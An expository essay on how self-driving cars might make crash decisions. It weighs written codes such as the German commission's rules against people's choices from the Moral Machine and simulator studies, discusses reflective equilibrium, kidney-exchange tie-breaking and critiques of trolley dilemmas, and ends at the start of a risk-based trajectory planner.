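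Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally. They also favoured women, athletic people and people of higher status, and weakly preferred pedestrians over passengers. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or about 53% to 47%. The strength of these preferences varied with users' age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, but none of these groups reversed any of them.

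The differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those whose nine effects were most alike. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and countries with French influence.

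The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where users also cared less about sparing humans over pets. Users in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and users in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

An engineer training a car on these choices therefore has to decide whose choices to use. A single model fitted to all the answers would give the most influence to countries where the website was popular, since the number of respondents per country in the cluster analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125. With a separate model for each cluster or country, a car would protect an old man less in some countries than in others.

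The users were also self-selected. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had gone to college, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match the American population in gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, apart from the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting cannot correct for whatever else makes someone visit such a website, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. The format may also have affected the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the apparent preference for treating lives unequally to the trolley-type design.

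The data set is large enough to test single scores properly. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted several models to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. A model with one score for all humans and another for all animals predicted 63.0% of new decisions. Giving every character its own score raised this to 73.2%. Distinctions between humans had added nothing in the simulator study, but they improved accuracy by about ten percentage points once there were enough data to detect them.

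The researchers then added two principles to the scores, a penalty for sides that the car could save only by swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. Accuracy rose to 76.3%. A neural network, which can learn any combination of features, reached 77.4%.

To see what the scores were missing, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas in which the network did much better. In one, a car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy. Their model with scores and principles predicted that users would spare the man 41.7% of the time, but they did so only 11.3% of the time. They spared the boy about 89% of the time, close to the roughly 90% of drivers who spared a child over an adult in the simulator experiment by Bergmann and colleagues. In another dilemma, the model predicted that most users would let the car hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally rather than a cat crossing legally, but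 78% spared the woman.

People seem to notice what kind of choice they face. When the two sides differ only in age, age counts for more than expected from the characters' separate scores, and the crossing signal counts for less. Agrawal and colleagues added a term for each of six types of dilemma, such as young against old and humans against animals, and accuracy rose to 77.1%, almost equal to the network's. So the problem can be fixed while keeping the model readable. But the simplest version of the proposal, a table with one value per kind of victim, would make a car behave quite differently from the people it was supposed to copy.

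### A vote among models

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) turned Moral Machine data into a working decision procedure. Ethicists have not agreed on the correct principles, so the researchers propose using society's judgement as an approximation. They would consult it only when a self-driving car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no legal constraint settles it.

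They began with 18.3 million comparisons by 1,303,778 people and fitted a separate model to each person. A model consists of 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. If *β* is a voter's list of weights and *x* and *z* are the features of two outcomes, then

P(voter prefers *x* to *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

The dot means multiplying each weight by the corresponding difference in features and adding the results. Φ converts the total into a probability using the normal distribution, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

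A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged all the lists of weights in advance. During a crash, the car would use the averaged weights to score each available outcome and choose the highest-scoring one.

This looks more like arithmetic than voting, and Noothigattu and colleagues introduced a property called swap-dominance to justify it. Suppose 20 voters rank three manoeuvres, A, B and C, in the following proportions, taken from an example in the paper.

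| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 |
| B, A, C | 7 |
| A, C, B | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 |

A swap-dominates B if each ranking that puts A above B has at least as many voters as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Seven voters rank the options A, B, C, and seven rank them B, A, C. Two rank them A, C, B, and two rank them B, C, A. Two rank them C, A, B, and none rank them C, B, A. So A swap-dominates B, and the same test shows that A swap-dominates C.

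Different voting rules can now disagree only a little. If voters name only their favourite, A and B tie with nine votes each and C gets two. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, A wins with 27 points against 25 for B and 8 for C. In a direct contest, A beats B by 11 to 9. A wins or ties under all three methods. The researchers prove that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins or ties for first under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never hurts an option for moving up in someone's ranking. In the averaged model, the option with the highest score always has this property, so engineers do not have to argue about which of these rules to use.

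However, the guarantee applies to the averaged model and not to the voters behind it. Averaging can let one voter with very consistent choices outweigh two with less consistent ones. Suppose that, for two of three voters, the weighted total favours X over Z by 1, and for the third it favours Z by 3. The average favours Z by one third, so the car chooses Z. But X has an 84% chance of being the voter's preference under each of the first two models and about a 0.1% chance under the third, so a vote that used these probabilities would give X 56% support.

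Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often this sort of mismatch occurs. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the choice of the averaged model with the winner of a Borda count among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging rarely changed the outcome. However, both sides of the comparison rely on the same fitted models, so these figures do not measure how well the system matches people's judgements. The researchers could not check the models against a real vote, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases.

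The individual models may be unreliable, because each voter made about 14 comparisons on average, fewer than the 23 weights in the voter's model. In a simulation with invented voters, 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner among five options only 74.6% of the time. That simulation had just 20 voters. Among a million, random errors will tend to cancel out, but a bias that many voters share will remain. The researchers also point to later work by Kim and colleagues, which improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help estimate everyone else's model.

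A smaller project may be a better example of the method. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organizations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the problem well and would be affected by the result. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and models trained on their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

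### Keeling's objections

In *Commentary*, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) challenged the simulator researchers' claim that cars should follow human decisions made in similar situations. The researchers had observed that people's intuitions vary with context and concluded that no ground truth in them holds in every context. Keeling first questioned how they reached that conclusion. He read it as a commitment to particularism, the view that no set of principles determines the right action in every situation, so one must judge case by case. Generalists hold that such a set exists. Evidence about how people's intuitions vary cannot easily settle that dispute, and Keeling asked for an explanation of how it could.

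Sütfeld and colleagues replied that they were describing intuitions and did not side with either particularists or generalists. If intuitions depend on context, researchers studying intuitions on the road should make their experiments resemble real traffic. Their reply answers the charge of particularism. A generalist can also accept that verdicts vary with context, since a single principle such as "endanger others as little as possible" requires a lower speed in fog than in sunshine.

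But the 2017 paper also argued that any decision system for a given context should be based on human decisions in that context. This does not follow from the variability of intuitions. In the footbridge experiment by Francis and colleagues, far more people pushed the man in virtual reality than endorsed pushing him on paper. Perhaps virtual reality made the five potential victims more vivid, or made the push feel like a game. A machine should copy the virtual-reality answers only if there is reason to think they are better than the answers on paper.

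Keeling's other objection is to inferring what cars ought to do from what people do. A description of behaviour does not by itself imply any instruction, which philosophers call the is-ought problem. The researchers could bridge the gap by claiming that the right action in a crash is whatever people would choose in a snap decision, but Keeling sees little reason to believe that. People cannot think critically in the moments before a crash, whereas a car's designers can take their time, so we may reasonably expect the car to decide better than a driver. He would start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that right principles are those people could reasonably agree to). He compares this to non-moral decisions, where an engineer would sooner give a car expected utility theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability, than have it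 imitate ordinary human judgement.

Sütfeld and colleagues replied that participants behaved in qualitatively similar ways whether they had one second or four to decide, and that their agreement at four seconds did not look like a breakdown of critical thinking. This is the weakest part of the reply. Their earlier paper reported that choices were significantly less consistent with one second, and that the reluctance to change lanes appeared only with four. Four seconds is also too short for a considered judgement, one that a person keeps after reflecting with relevant information and time. Agreement among participants shows that their choices were not arbitrary, but not that they were right.

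The researchers argue more convincingly against Keeling's alternative. Philosophers do not agree on which moral theory is best, and the theories are hard to apply. Utilitarianism might require a car to hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because he is more likely to survive, which would punish him for being careful. It also does not specify how to measure the harm of different outcomes. Keeling's comparison with expected utility theory fails for a similar reason, since that theory specifies how to combine probabilities and values but not which values to use.

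The is-ought problem also affects written rules, because a commission's writing down a norm does not imply that cars ought to obey it. Supporters of the German code justify it by appealing to fair procedure and public reasons. Supporters of simulated choices need their own justification, and the data they should collect depends on which one they choose. If they argue that widely shared intuitions are evidence of what is right, they should ask people who know the facts and have had time to think. If they argue that people exposed to a risk deserve a say in how machines distribute it, they need a representative sample of road users. A simulator study of students and conference visitors who had at most four seconds meets neither standard. Moral Machine users could take longer, but they were not a representative sample and nothing obliged them to think carefully. The food charity's voters come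 closest to meeting both standards.

Sütfeld and colleagues end their reply by claiming less than they did in 2017. They say that cars should not copy people unreflectively, and they allow engineers to add rules to a fitted model. They argue that simulated choices can help to decide between conflicting theories, draw attention to neglected matters such as the value of animals, and reveal where a theory clashes with a society's intuitions. Keeling's objection does not rule out any of these uses, because each still requires someone to judge how much weight the choices deserve.

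They also argue that choices can supply starting values for the numbers that rules leave open. Choices could do this in principle, but value-of-life scores are the wrong numbers to use. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer to save a young patient over an old one with a probability of 0.9, the young patient's life does not necessarily have nine times the value. The scores measure how consistently people choose one side. If every participant spares a person over a dog, the fitted difference between their scores grows without limit, whether participants think the person is worth ten dogs or ten million. To find out how much risk to a person's life participants would accept to save a dog, researchers would have to vary that risk until participants split evenly between the two options. Neither the simulator study nor the Moral Machine varied the risk.

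## The case for combining rules and choices

Written codes leave out numbers that a self-driving car needs, and people's choices come without reasons. Someone who accepts both criticisms may want to use the codes and the choices to correct each other. The best-known account of how to do this in ethics comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who sketched it in 1951 and named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

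### Going back and forth

Rawls's procedure starts from considered moral judgements, leaving out those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. One then looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, one can amend the principle or give up the judgement, continuing until they fit. Rawls treated a few judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable principle has to match.

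Suppose a member of a commission starts with the principle that a car must never put a person at any risk to save an animal. She also thinks a car should brake for a dog even if braking gives its passenger a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise. She is sure of this after thinking it over, so she amends the principle to allow negligible risks. Then she notices that she would rather spare a jogger than a fat man. This conflicts with her principle that lives count equally, and she can't think of an exception she would accept if she were the fat man, so she gives up the judgement. Later she works out that if a million cars a day brake for dogs, about one passenger a day will be bruised, and she may want to reconsider which risks count as negligible.

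### From one person to a public

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) adapts reflective equilibrium to public policy. Surveys such as the Moral Machine supply people's judgements, and deliberation is used to seek coherence among public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles.

They reject simply programming cars to follow whichever preferences are strongest. In the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, people's preference for sparing the young was weaker than their preference for sparing the law-abiding, so the ranking depends on the region. Some preferences should also have no influence, however strong they are. The website did not test whether users would favour their own ethnic group, but smaller trolley studies have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some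 discriminate by race, class or disability.

Ignoring the public is no better, in their view. The bioethicist John Harris calls the Moral Machine work "useless" for deciding whom cars should spare. But the moral theories that would replace it conflict, even when they all give people equal standing. In the trolley problem, for instance, a utilitarian would save the five, while a strict egalitarian would presumably flip a coin to give each of the six people an even chance. Officials could pick whichever theory suits their prejudices. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers.

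Savulescu and colleagues therefore treat an intuition as evidence, which is weaker if someone traces it to prejudice or bias and stronger if people in different cultures share it. They also give public attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree about the ethics and less where there is a consensus. A preference for one's own ethnic group gets little weight because it reflects prejudice and there is a consensus against it. The preference for saving more people gets more weight because users in every cluster had it and the main ethical theories disagree about when to decide by the number of people saved.

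A referendum would be a simpler way to consult the public, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, object that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. The collective procedure can also produce an algorithm that a computer can run. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics*, used it to create one for allocating ventilators in a pandemic. Engineers who want to combine rules and choices still have to decide where in the program each one operates.

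### Rules that filter the options

The simplest way to combine the two is to use rules to exclude options and a model of people's choices to rank the rest. The voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues would do this, using its models of voters only where the law did not settle the matter.

Kim and colleagues, who discussed the robotic wheelchair, object to using rules merely as limits on what a machine learns from observation. They argue that the is-ought problem returns whether the machine learns norms or plain facts within those limits. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks people's choices need no further justification. A designer could argue that when defensible rules permit several actions, the people exposed to the risk should choose among them. That moral claim needs its own defence, but it is much more modest than the claim that machines ought to reflect human preferences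 in general. Kim and colleagues reject the general claim because people often cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery.

They would instead have a principle set a condition and use observation to test whether an action meets it. Under one of their principles, an ambulance may use its siren to arrive sooner only if sirens would still work even if every ambulance used them on every trip. Research on drivers can help establish whether they would then start ignoring sirens. Similarly, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it, but can be acceptable where other drivers make allowances. This approach treats people's attitudes as facts about how they will behave. It is a sensible way to program ordinary driving, but it helps little with choosing a victim, because drivers' expectations do not determine who should die.

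Filtering options cannot enforce the German code's ban on selecting a victim by age, because the ban applies to the reason for a manoeuvre. The code forbids hitting an adult instead of a child because of their ages, but the same manoeuvre may be lawful if the software selects it for another reason. To enforce the ban, engineers have to change the model that ranks the options.

### Removing a forbidden factor

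In their reply to Keeling, Sütfeld and colleagues proposed that engineers fit a model to choices people make in simulations, then adjust its parameters or remove individual factors until it complies with the law or a moral theory. They think this is feasible because the model's parameters are easy to interpret.

Their own obstacle model, however, has separate scores for a boy, a man and a woman, with no number for age alone that an engineer could delete. To remove age and gender, engineers would have to give them all the same score and decide what it should be. The car would sacrifice a dog for an adult more readily if they chose the boy's 2.76 than if they chose the woman's 1.79.

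The cluster model already gives all single humans the same score, so it shows what happens next. With only the lane terms left to decide between two people, drivers would hit the one in their own lane about 62% of the time. Sütfeld and colleagues also found a slight preference for the left lane, worth 0.15, which changes the 62% to about 65% for a car that starts on the left and 58% for one that starts on the right. (Taken literally, their printed formula would turn the reluctance to switch lanes into a tendency to switch, so anyone reusing the number should check the sign.)

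A car that always took the more probable option would stay in its lane every time, turning a mild tendency among about a hundred participants into a fixed policy. Staying in lane may be a good default, but the car would do it because the engineers had removed the model's other terms, not because anyone had argued for it. If they removed the lane terms too, the model would rate the two people as exactly equal, and the car would need a written rule or a lottery to choose between them.

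A model can also use another feature as a proxy for the one that engineers remove. In an invented example, participants decide whom to spare in 1,000 crashes, each involving two pedestrians, one of whom has a walking aid. The person with the aid is older in 800 of the crashes, and the two are the same age in the other 200. Participants care only about age. They spare the younger person in 640 of the 800 crashes, and when the ages are equal they spare each person half the time.

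A logistic model with weights for both features gives the right explanation. The weight for being younger is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the weight for the walking aid is zero. If engineers delete age from the data and fit the model again, the aid is the only feature left to explain why participants spared the person without it in 640 + 100 = 740 crashes. The weight for not having the aid becomes ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05.

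| Model | Weight for being younger | Weight for having no walking aid |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted with age | 1.39 | 0 |
| Age weight deleted after fitting | None | 0 |
| Fitted again without age | None | 1.05 |

If the car always protects the person with the higher score, the refitted model makes it hit the person with the aid in all 1,000 crashes. In 800 of them it hits the older person, as it would have with age still in the model. In the other 200, where participants had no preference, it now always hits the person who has difficulty walking.

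Rule 9 covers physical constitution, so a German inspector would probably also object to the walking aid. But walking speed and height also correlate with age, and the car needs to measure how fast people move. Swapping an old pedestrian for a young one in a simulated crash would not expose the problem if both had walking aids, because the refitted model would treat them alike. The inspector would have to simulate many realistic crashes and compare how often the car hit older and younger people.

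Deleting the weight after fitting avoids the problem in this example, but engineers who want a car to ignore age first have to collect data on it. They can also assign features at random, so that young characters have walking aids as often as old ones. Leaving age out of the description is riskier, since participants who read about a pedestrian with a walking frame are likely to imagine someone old. Kim and colleagues point out that omitting race from the Moral Machine was an ethical choice, and that the result neither describes a culture accurately nor evaluates its preferences.

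### Breaking ties between kidney patients

People's choices have a smaller role if they only decide between options that the rules rate as equal. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested this design on kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. Two or more of these patients may be able to exchange donors in a cycle. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

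In the researchers' baseline, the software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but several sets often tie. For example, a patient with blood type A may have a type B donor, while two type B patients each have a type A donor. Either type B patient could swap with the type A patient, but the other has to wait. Incidental details of the software determine which one waits.

The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty responses favoured considering age and 10 opposed it, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour came next, with 53 in favour and 5 against, followed by general health, with 44 in favour and 9 against. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable factor. The researchers kept the three most popular attributes and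 gave each two values, which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then chose between the profiles in each of the 28 possible pairs.

From these 8,092 choices, the researchers estimated a score *p* for each profile, using the formula

P(choose *i* over *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

This is the logistic choice model in another form, with *p* as the exponential of a value-of-life score.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
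|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
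| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Age did not settle everything, since a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored higher than a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission.

The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks, from the solutions that reach that number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues chose not to let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because no participant had compared one patient with two.

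In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, both the ordinary and the adapted software matched about 61.7% of patients overall. The ordinary software matched every profile at about that rate, while the adapted version matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The difference occurred almost entirely among hard-to-match pairs, which had a type O patient or a type AB donor.

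The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones running from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. This largely answers the complaint that such scores measure how consistently people choose rather than how much a life is worth. The sizes of the scores could still matter when a tie involves several patients. Under the original scores, a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile total 1.003, while two patients with the second profile total 0.472, so the first pair is favored. Under the evenly spaced scores, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the second pair is favored. Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations.

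Patients with the lowest scores lost a lot, even though the scores were used only to break ties. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the rule rates the options as equal. If the rule's only aim is to maximize the number of transplants, using age to choose between tied patients does not violate it. The German code treats a child and an adult as equal because it requires equal treatment, so breaking that tie by age would defeat its purpose, though a lottery would not.

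The design also depends on how often ties occur. Transplants are counted in whole numbers, so ties between solutions are common. In a car, the frequency of ties would depend on the tolerance engineers set for crash risks, and a wider tolerance would give people's choices more influence.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real kidney exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and others to help set the scores, with expert advice on matters such as the prognosis after skin cancer. They also warn that leaving race out of the profiles can leave less visible forms of bias.

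### Learning a principle from cases

A learning system can use rules and choices to revise each other, instead of assigning them to separate stages. In Conitzer and colleagues' approach, a theory's verdict can be one of the features from which a classifier learns. They illustrate the theoretical part of the approach with a game in which one player has $100 and can give any part of it to a second player, after the experimenter triples it. If she gives $50, he receives $150 and may return as much as he likes. A purely selfish player would return nothing, but people usually return something, probably because they think it wrong to exploit her trust. The classifier could use the verdict of a theory that condemned such betrayal, and learn from people's judgements how much weight to give it.

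The results could also show where the theory is incomplete. In standard game theory, letting a train kill one person and diverting it to kill another are symmetrical options, although many people see a moral difference. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one option as passive. The human judgements may also need revision, because the classifier may reject some of those used to train it. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the classifier rejects a judgement for not fitting the pattern, while a person should have a reason to think it wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, an abolitionist's answers would have looked like mistakes to such a classifier.

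In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) have experts choose the factors and the public judge dilemmas built from them. A program then extracts a principle that fits the majority's answers. In the paper's example, a patient refuses medicine, and a robot caregiver must either accept this or notify a doctor. Each action has a whole-number score for how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties: to prevent harm, provide benefit and respect autonomy. The program starts with a condition that every action meets and tightens it until it excludes the actions people rejected. If the condition no longer covers all the actions they preferred, the program adds another condition. Under the resulting principle, the robot should notify the doctor if refusing the medicine would cause any harm or forfeit a substantial benefit.

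The researchers also tried the method on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, using about 15,500 answers from roughly 1,200 people. The two sides differed in number, gender and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, but not in age, so people could not choose by age. The majority always spared the side crossing legally, even when the car then hit two people instead of one. In the full Moral Machine data, however, the preference for saving more lives was stronger than the preference for sparing people who crossed legally. Awad, Anderson and colleagues did not expect their small set to match the overall results, but the difference shows how much the results can depend on which dilemmas the designers select.

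The extracted principle also contains unnecessary conditions. A single condition about legal crossing would fit all 16 majority verdicts, but the program added others about gender and the number of young people. Because the principle is readable, an expert could find and remove them, which would be much harder with a neural network.

The researchers would also let citizens' preferences decide where experts disagree and all their positions are defensible. They think the German commission's statements on numbers and on passengers were inconclusive because its members disagreed. The public's rule favouring people who cross legally, for example, might support protecting a car's driver when the pedestrians at risk are breaking the law.

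### What gives way

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that it has no rule for when to stop and lets the designer choose whether to revise a principle or a judgement. Suppose a car must hit either a man of 30 or a woman of 80, and most people would spare the man. One designer keeps the ban on weighing age and dismisses the preference as prejudice. Another keeps the preference and amends the ban, using an argument from Harris. According to Savulescu, Harris proposed that everyone should have a "fair innings" of around 70 years of life. This favours the man because only the woman has reached that age, though it would not favour a child over a 40-year-old. Both designers end up with principles and judgements that fit together, and either could stop there because the result suited them.

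The mixed designs leave similar room for judgment, since someone has to decide, for example, that the number of transplants comes before age or that a walking aid is a forbidden factor. Awad, Anderson and colleagues admit that they have no method for choosing the factors and that experts' choices are often biased. They suggest that citizens help propose factors and that experts screen them.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that anyone who builds a machine on a moral theory has to choose the theory, and prejudice can affect that choice just as easily. They can add that a policy does not need a final stopping point, since a legislature can revise it when someone produces a better argument. These replies show that reflective equilibrium is no worse than its rivals, but they do not make its results less arbitrary. The tests that Savulescu and colleagues apply do make them less arbitrary,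 because a designer can use the tests to reject a preference for one's own ethnic group for reasons that do not depend on the result the designer wants.

The tests are less helpful with age. Moral theories disagree about whether age should count, which by these tests should give public preferences more weight, but the German commission regarded its ban on considering age as a requirement of equal treatment. People who disagree about the ban will also disagree about whether there is an ethical consensus for it. A commission could at least limit its own discretion by publishing, before it sees any survey results, which factors it will study, what evidence of bias would disqualify a preference, and which rules it is willing to amend. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason. The commission would still choose which rules to protect, but people could challenge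 that choice before anyone knew which side the data favoured.

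## The case against using crash dilemmas at all

The German commission, the simulator researchers and the designers who combine rules with choices all argue about cases in which a car cannot stop and has to hit someone. Some philosophers and engineers think these are the wrong cases to argue about. One objection is that a dilemma cannot show whether a machine behaves well. Another, independent objection is that a self-driving car will hardly ever face one.

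### What philosophers use dilemmas for

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, begins with the origin of the trolley problem. Philippa Foot invented the runaway tram case for a paper on abortion. People have strong views about abortion and few about trams, so the case let her examine the underlying issue without provoking the usual argument. She compared cases that prompt different intuitions and looked for the feature that explains the difference. Her explanation was that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them.

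According to LaCroix, such a comparison supports only the conclusion that if your intuitions are roughly like this, then this principle explains them. The cases have no set correct answers, so a reader with other intuitions has not given a wrong one, and has not refuted Foot either. Philosophers make these cases hard on purpose and vary the details until people's intuitions change.

In machine learning, a benchmark is a data set together with a measure of how well a model does on it. A score of 85% for labeling test pictures is meaningful because somebody knows what is in the pictures. If researchers use the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas as a benchmark, the answers counted as correct are whatever most users chose, and a high score shows that a car agrees with those users. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat this score as a measure of how ethical the car is.

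Suppose the benchmark consists of choices between a child and an adult, and in every case most users spared the child. A car that always saves the child scores 100%. A car that obeys the German ban on weighing age and chooses at random scores about 50%, so the benchmark ranks it as far less ethical. LaCroix worries that companies could call a car ethical because it did well on such a benchmark, and that the flaw will be harder for researchers to see once everyone uses the benchmark.

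LaCroix does accept some uses of dilemmas. Philosophers can keep using them to raise new questions. If one moral theory turned out to be correct, engineers could use dilemmas to check whether a machine followed it. Someone who believes there are no moral facts could use survey answers to measure what the public finds acceptable, and LaCroix agrees that this is the closest they can get to measuring ethics. But he insists that researchers must know what they are measuring and that it must represent what they care about.

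LaCroix's argument is strong against using dilemmas as a benchmark, but weaker against using them as a training set. LaCroix's targets include the voting system by Noothigattu and colleagues, but they offered society's judgement only as an approximation, not as moral fact. Whether a vote should decide how cars behave is a political question that cannot be answered from the history of thought experiments. A test based on a written code has the same limitation as one based on a survey, since passing it shows only that the car obeys the code.

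LaCroix also goes too far in claiming that the cases have no right answers. Some Moral Machine cases are easy, such as a choice between killing a man and killing a cat. Killing the man would be wrong on almost any moral view. Easy cases can therefore expose gross errors in a car's choices, though passing them proves little.

### Whether a car ever has to choose

David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. He thinks that a self-driving car could not, in theory, be unable to prevent an accident, according to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) in the French car magazine Caradisiac. The magazine adds a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

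The magazine has reason to be sceptical. In January 2026, a Waymo car was passing a school in Santa Monica at about 27 km/h, under the limit of 40, when a child ran out from behind a parked SUV. Lautier's *Un robotaxi Waymo renverse un enfant* reports that the car detected the child at once and braked hard, but still hit the child at just under 10 km/h. The child had minor injuries. Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 22 km/h.

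This case shows that a self-driving car can get into a crash it cannot avoid, but it involved no dilemma because braking was plainly the right response. The car's earlier choice of speed mattered more. Constant braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, which here was at least 27² − 10² = 629 (with speeds in km/h). Since 25² is 625, a car braking equally hard from the same spot at 25 km/h would have stopped just in time. Driving 2 km/h slower past the double-parked cars would therefore have helped this child more than any rule about whom to hit.

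Critics of dilemmas want engineers and regulators to focus on everyday driving decisions. De Freitas and colleagues, who had questioned the dilemmas in an earlier paper, called in 2021 for "more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles". Such a test might send a car past a row of parked vans near a school and check whether it slows down before anyone appears. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes two existing standards that these tests could use. One is "roadmanship", which means driving safely, creating no hazards and responding well to hazards that others create. The other is the "competent and careful" driver in United Nations guidelines.

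A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 also supports the call for competence tests. A self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was walking her bicycle across a road. LaCroix notes that the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "person" and "other object", and that it made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A rule about people's ages is useless in a car that cannot identify whether something is a person.

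The rarity of crash dilemmas may justify spending less time on them, but it is a poor reason to ignore them. LaCroix himself points out that if a car can meet one at all, it will have to react somehow. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and argues that trolley cases can inform the ethics of automated vehicles.

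Other objections would hold even if dilemmas were common. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarizes several that Himmelreich raised in 2018. Trolley cases leave out uncertainty, since a philosopher can assume that a heavy man will stop the trolley. They also present car design as a purely moral problem, even though people who disagree about morality still have to agree on laws for the roads they share.

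### What dilemmas lead people to expect

Talking about dilemmas may also give the public a false picture of self-driving cars. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, cite an earlier study in which potential buyers considered ethical dilemmas the most important issue for carmakers to address. They surveyed 406 people on eight dilemmas in which a car could stay in its lane or swerve, sparing pedestrians but putting its passengers at risk. About half the participants had only 15 seconds per dilemma. Unlike users of the Moral Machine, participants could also answer "no preference".

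Participants chose to swerve in 62.5% of answers and to continue in 18.6%, and expressed no preference in 18.9%. A survey that forced them to choose would have recorded a preference in the 18.9% as well, and a machine trained on the results would have learned from those forced choices. Participants still tended to favour larger groups and people who obeyed the traffic lights, so adding a no-preference option did not overturn the Moral Machine's findings on those points.

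The participants then read six descriptions of self-driving cars, all based on real data, and rated how likely they would be to use each car. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 for neutral descriptions, 0.43 for those that emphasized crashes, and 0.69 for those that mentioned benefits and compared the crashes with those of human drivers. The researchers conclude that people's attitudes depend heavily on framing and that public debate should describe the cars realistically.

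That conclusion is reasonable, but the survey did not measure the effect of the dilemmas, because every participant had seen them before rating the cars. To find out whether dilemmas distort expectations, researchers would need a comparison group that had not seen any.

### Dividing up risk

Many critics want engineers to ask how much risk a car should impose on each road user, rather than whom it should hit. A car imposes some risk whenever it moves, so this question applies to all driving, with the unavoidable crash as an extreme case.

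At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that works this way. It generates many possible paths for the next few moments and calculates a risk for each road user on each path:

*R* = *p* × *H*

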